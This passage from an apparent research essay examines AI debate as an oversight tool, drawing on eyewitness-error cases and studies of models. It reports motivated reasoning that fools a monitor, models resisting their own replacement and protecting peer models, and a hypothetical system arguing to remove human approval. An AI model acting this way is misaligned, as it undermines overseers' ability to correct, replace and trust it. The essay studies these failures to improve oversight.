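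That information has often been lost by the time of a trial. Wells and Bradfield (1998) showed students a recording of a gunman and then a set of photographs that didn't include him, so everyone who chose a photograph was wrong. Some were then told "Good, you identified the suspect", and they later remembered having been more certain when they chose and having had a better view. A witness who gets this kind of feedback can sincerely tell a jury that they were sure from the start.

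This partly reconciles the early experiments with the later ones. A witness's confidence is informative when it reflects the strength of the memory, but much less so after other people's reactions have changed it. A debater gets many such reactions in training, because it is rewarded for every win, whether or not anyone has learned more about the question. The closest equivalent to a proper line-up would be to record the probability the model gives its answer before it has argued the question or been rewarded for that answer.

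### What exposed the mistakes

Jennifer Thompson, a student in North Carolina, studied her attacker's face during a rape in 1984 so she could identify him later. She picked Ronald Cotton from photographs and again from a line-up, and a jury convicted him. At Cotton's second trial in 1987, Thompson saw Bobby Poole, who had reportedly boasted of the crime in prison, and said she had never seen him before. A jury convicted Cotton again. In 1995 a DNA test excluded Cotton and matched Poole.

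The adversarial process partly worked, because the defence found the right man and brought him to court. But the judge kept the evidence against Poole from the jury, and Thompson's sincere mistake stood until a test produced evidence that didn't depend on her memory. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States for *Convicting the Innocent* (2011) and found that mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to about three quarters of them. In more than half of the trial records he obtained for those cases, the witness had been unsure at first.

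These cases show what could still correct an error after cross-examination had failed. They can't show how often cross-examination succeeds, because when it exposes a mistaken witness, the jury acquits or the prosecutor drops the case, leaving no conviction for a DNA test to overturn later.

An AI opponent can sometimes supply evidence of this kind, such as a quoted passage or an input that makes a program fail. On the deployment question, though, nobody may have run the decisive test yet, so the most useful thing the opponent can do may be to propose one.

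Suppose one fix in 100 changes the backup routine, and one in 20 of those changes would cause a catastrophe. That gives the earlier figure of 5 catastrophes per 10,000 fixes. The 3,000 clean fixes would include only about 30 changes to the backup routine. If engineers tried another 60 on a copy of the company's data, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe ($1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$).

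The opponent could ask for this without suspecting backups, by requesting 60 trials of every kind of fix, or 6,000 trials if there were 100 kinds. That is a lot of testing, but even an opponent that shares the system's optimism could be required to name a test that would settle the matter. Someone other than the debaters should run it, since a sincere debater may also interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

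### Questioning a copy instead of a memory

A human witness reports a memory that nobody else can inspect. Thompson could describe a face but couldn't explain how she recognised it, so the defence had no reasoning to challenge. A debater's argument is easier to test, because an opponent can ask where each premise comes from. This helps less when a premise is a judgement that the model can't explain, such as a general sense that its fixes are safe. A judge who accepts that premise because the model is usually right is treating the model much like an eyewitness.

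Questioning can also change a witness, because each retelling, and each reaction to it, may alter what the person remembers and how sure they feel. A court cannot return a witness to their state before questioning, or an expert to their state before they knew who was paying. Developers can save a copy of a model before a debate and start each round of questioning from that same point. They could ask one copy about the 3,000 fixes as part of the deployment dispute and another as part of a routine audit in which nothing about its own freedom is at stake. A large difference between the answers would suggest that the stake affects the model's judgement.

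However, repeatedly questioning copies of one model doesn't provide independent witnesses, because the copies share any errors left by their training. Two bystanders who saw a theft from different places may make different mistakes, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

Developers can also retrain a model after a mistake is found, whereas a court can only correct its verdict. DNA evidence showed who had committed the crime, but Thompson has said that she still saw Cotton's face in her memories of the attack for some time afterwards. Retraining could likewise change a model's answers about deployment before it changes the judgement behind them. Engineers could check for this by looking at decisions that depend on the same judgement, such as how many tests the system runs before it modifies the backup routine.

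## Self-serving reasoning in AI models, and whether an opposing model shares it

Unlike opposing human advocates, two copies of one AI model may be biased in the same direction. How much this matters for debate depends on whether models reason their way to conclusions that suit them, and whether the opposing model would notice.

### Reasoning bent towards a rewarded answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one setting they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and in four others for following a fixed preference, such as always choosing a quick payoff over a larger, later one. They then gave each trained model written principles that required the opposite behavior and tested it on about 60 new questions.

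As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and wrote reasoning that made the violations look acceptable. One model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the quick payoff, reasoning that it might not need the larger one in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would help combat racism by making people angry and so raising awareness. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which starts from a desired conclusion and gathers support for it.

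A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average score rose during training in all five settings. One of the researchers scored 50 of the same examples and came within one point of Gemini's score on 46 of them. The prompt made rationalising easy by asking the model being trained which response it thought was correct before it considered the principles. Without that question, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

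The researchers also tested whether a second model would be persuaded. An untrained copy of Llama monitored whether each response followed the principles, judging once from the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. They counted the violations the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in every setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, it was at most 2 of 60 examples at any stage.

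The monitor saw only one side, as a judge in consultancy does, so the experiment doesn't show what an opponent would have added. But a judge in debate is weaker than the debaters by design, so the small monitor is the closer comparison. Its results suggest that a judge should, where possible, record a view before reading the argument. The monitor could do this because it had written principles to compare each answer with. Engineers deciding whether to drop approval of software fixes have no such principles.

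The conclusions in this experiment suited the training reward but gave the model no extra freedom or power. Training could also reward conclusions that do. For example, a system rewarded for finishing fixes quickly might learn to treat human approval as an obstacle, then produce reasons for removing it. This is an extrapolation from the results, which Howe and Carroll didn't test.

### Reversing the model's role

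Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models something closer to a stake of their own. Each model had to decide twice whether a company should replace one AI system with another, once as the deployed system and once as the proposed replacement. Both times it was given the same benchmark scores, which put the replacement ahead by up to 5 percentage points on average.

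Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but recommended switching when it was the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 3.5% of the time, and a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning did it 77.7% of the time. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A model that answered by coin flip would score 25%, but it would also recommend against itself in both roles 25% of the time, which the researchers found to be extremely rare.

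When models were in the role of the deployed system, they often invented costs of switching, such as operational risks, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate replacement. They did this most when the candidate's lead was under 2 points, where the right decision is debatable. The researchers also asked each model to decide as an outside evaluator. The models' answers as the candidate tracked these neutral answers. In the most biased models, the answers as the deployed system matched the neutral ones only weakly and sometimes tended to go the other way. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from resisting replacement.

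More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. The models may have weighed the evidence better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated lowered its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, but this drop could be chance, because the usual rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

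A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model can be consistent by always deferring. In another test, with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores.

### Biased reasoning and sincere belief

Neither experiment shows that a model believed its own argument. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can accurately write down slanted reasoning, or write a careful, balanced argument that had nothing to do with its answer.

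The role-reversal results are, if anything, evidence that the model has no settled belief about the upgrade, if believing a claim means keeping the same stance however someone asks. The model changes its recommendation with its role, so it may be playing the part in its prompt. The neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because an outside evaluator has no side to argue. A better control would have the model speak for an ordinary product, such as accounting software that a company is about to replace. If its answers reversed just as often, advocacy would explain the result without self-preservation.

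However, people can sincerely adopt whichever view suits their role, as the negotiators in the motorcycle lawsuit did. A model's judgement might likewise shift with its stake in the outcome and be sincere each time. Migliarini and colleagues claim only to measure what models choose, not why they choose it.

Researchers have also begun to look for motivated reasoning in models' internal activations. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applies probes to these activations before and after the model writes out its reasoning. Such a probe might show that the model reached its conclusion before writing the argument, but the model can still believe that conclusion.

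These studies show that models sometimes produce one-sided arguments for conclusions that suit their reward or role. A model that holds the same false belief in every role is harder for debate to expose, because an opposing copy of it would hold that belief too.

### Self-play against one's own mistakes

In self-play, both debaters start with the same knowledge and gaps. If both think 91 is prime, both report 26 primes up to 100, neither asks to split the range, and the judge sees them agree. Training doesn't correct the mistake either, because in a zero-sum game neither debater gains on the other when both give the same answer.

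Debaters can also share a mistake while disagreeing about something else. Two copies of a model might argue about how much harm it does to wait for approval while both assume that future fixes will resemble past ones, so the judge never hears that assumption questioned. The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the assumption is true, because it shows only that neither debater expected to gain by attacking it.

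Shared premises can also weaken a good objection. Irving and colleagues point out that the opposing debater's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the human judge doesn't. Since a debate explores only one path through the possible arguments, the opposing debater may never get to establish that premise.

Self-play did help judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but both debaters in that experiment could search a text containing the evidence. Without such evidence, two copies of a model discussing a question may add little to one copy thinking alone. *TRACE* (2026) makes the modelling assumption that debate among copies of one model approximates a single agent, and that each added participant helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the others'.

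Cooperative discussion can spread a mistake. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of copies of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, worked on hard maths problems. At least one copy found the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team's final answer was right only 20.7% of the time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that discussion made three agents more likely to all agree on a wrong answer, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes mixed groups of models converging on errors. The participants could adopt each other's answers without penalty, whereas a debater in a zero-sum game would be conceding. These results are therefore a reason to keep the two sides opposed.

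### How often different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, using a different model as the opponent would solve most of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points, and by about 7 in a second comparison of 349 models.

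Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the overlap exceeds what accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5$$

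The measure that Goel and colleagues use also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate models made mistakes more similar to those of comparably accurate models from other developers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses to the same prompt where the better response was known. Each model picked the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the usual formula, three such judges provide about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. In a wider group of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between models from the same developer (0.40).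 Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), which were right only about 66% of the time.

These averages give a rough idea of how often a second model would share a mistake by one of the three leading judges:

| Second model | Wrong when the first is wrong | Wrong when the first is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 8% | 8% |
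| Another of the three leading judges | 60% | 4% |
| A small open-weight model | 45% | 33% |

An opponent from a rival developer would therefore have missed more than half of the same errors. The small model misses somewhat fewer, but it also rejects a third of the correct verdicts, so a judge would have to separate its valid objections from its mistaken ones.

How often models make the same error varies with the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the same questions. All four gave the same wrong answer to 14% of 1,000 broader questions with up to ten options, 3% of 198 graduate-level science questions and none of 60 competition maths problems. Where they shared a wrong answer, none of the four would have contested it unprompted.

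Forecasting is more like the deployment question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation comes from the events, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, three model forecasts of no catastrophe are much less reassuring than three independent ones would be.

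But an error that many models share is rarely shared by all of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. A debate could use a lone correct answer that a majority vote would discard, if the dissenting model can show the judge why the others are wrong.

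In all these studies, models answer questions or compare responses. None of the studies measures whether a model could find the flaw if it were rewarded for looking, or whether models share mistakes about their own freedom more often than other mistakes.

### Paying a debater to attack what it believes

A zero-sum reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on what the debater believes, so a debater can have an incentive to attack a conclusion it shares. The strength of that incentive depends on whether the rules let it agree with its opponent. Suppose Bob can give the same answer as Alice and win half the time. He then gains by attacking her answer only if he has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge. If the rules require him to oppose her, he gains from any objection that raises his chance of winning, say from 10% to 30%, even if he is nearly certain that she is right.

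The reward can therefore lead Bob to look for a flaw that he doesn't expect to find. In the prime-counting case, if Bob has to dispute the total of 26, he could test each number that Alice calls prime. Even if he had believed her total at first, he would soon find that 7 × 13 = 91, and the judge could check it.

This works only if Bob can think of the objection. Training reinforces only arguments that a model has tried, which is why Buhl and colleagues want evidence that debaters explore enough. Suppose Bob would win 80% of the debates in which he objected that changes to the backup routine are dangerous, but he raises this objection in only 1 debate in 10,000. Over 5,000 training debates, there is about a 61% chance that he never raises it. If he raised it in 1 debate in 100, it would come up about 50 times, and training could make it a habit.

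Bob also needs to support the objection with a calculation, a document or a test result that the judge can check. If he suggests that a change to the backup routine could destroy data, but the logs contain no such case, he has only raised a possibility. Alice will sincerely reply that 3,000 fixes have caused no such loss.

Bob may make a good objection even if he doesn't believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, debaters won less often when they argued against their beliefs, but a second model tended to rate those arguments as clearer and more relevant.

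### An AI judge that would benefit

An AI judge deciding whether AI systems may act without approval could share the debaters' mistake and also stand to gain from the same verdict.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama scored 51%. A judge that makes the same error as a debater will mark the error as correct without favouring the debater on purpose.

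There is also some evidence that models favour related models. In the test with real model names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested engaged in misaligned behaviour that protected another model. Neither study had models judge debates, so it is unknown how much a judge's stake would change its verdicts.

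A biased judge also removes Bob's incentive to find good objections, which is what makes forced opposition useful. If the judge accepts unreviewed deployment 95% of the time whatever Bob says, Bob wins 5% of debates whether he gives his best objection or none, so training doesn't reward the better objection. A human judge who already believes the false claim could have the same effect, but the company can at least choose one who gains nothing from the verdict.

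### What the remedies require

Four remedies could help when the debaters share a false belief, and each depends on something different:

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | A matching question that the model doesn't recognise as a test | A false belief that the model applies to every system |
| Opponent from another developer | Similar ability and different errors | Mistakes common to most models |
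| Opponent trained to attack the conclusion | An objection within its reach, and a judge who can assess it | A flaw that it never thinks to look for |
| Objection supplied by a person | Someone who suspects the right weakness | Flaws in work that people don't understand |

**Role reversal** is the easiest test to run. The payments company could ask the system whether another company's software, with the same record of 3,000 fixes, should be allowed to deploy without approval. Suppose the company tries 200 variations, and the system recommends dropping approval in 120 when it would benefit, but in only 70 of those 120 when it wouldn't. The other 50 recommendations appear to depend on whether the system benefits, so the company should discount them. The 70 may still be wrong, because a model that sincerely overrates all automated software gives the same answer in both roles. The company could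 test an AI judge the same way, with transcripts that differ only in who would benefit.

**An opponent from another developer** has some evidence in its favour. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors, all written by a model that Song's logs record as Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the pair's advantage may have come more from the outside model's ability than from the difference between the models. A weaker outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its work in a fresh session. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

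Evidence on how much the developer matters is mixed. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, a larger gap than Hossain and colleagues found. A rival's model might also have an opposing stake when the question is which company's system to use, but not when the question is whether AI systems in general need approval.

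**An opponent trained to attack a given conclusion** would always argue for keeping approval. The forced opponents in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues are the closest evidence that this can work, but judges in those experiments also accepted fewer correct answers. The company could measure how often the opponent defeats safe proposals by including some that it already knows are safe. Suppose half the proposals are unsafe. If the opponent defeats 80% of the unsafe ones and 60% of the safe ones, a win for the opponent raises the chance that a proposal is unsafe only from 50% to 57%. If it defeats 20% of the safe ones instead, a win raises the chance to 80%.

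**An objection from a person** can help even if both models make the same errors. An engineer who once lost data to a faulty backup could ask which of the 3,000 fixes touched the backup routine and how anyone tested them. She wouldn't need to know the answer or follow every fix. The opponent could search the logs for her, and the debate could address a question that neither copy would have raised. But she would need enough experience to suspect the backups, and people with the relevant experience will be harder to find as AI systems take on work that no engineer has done.
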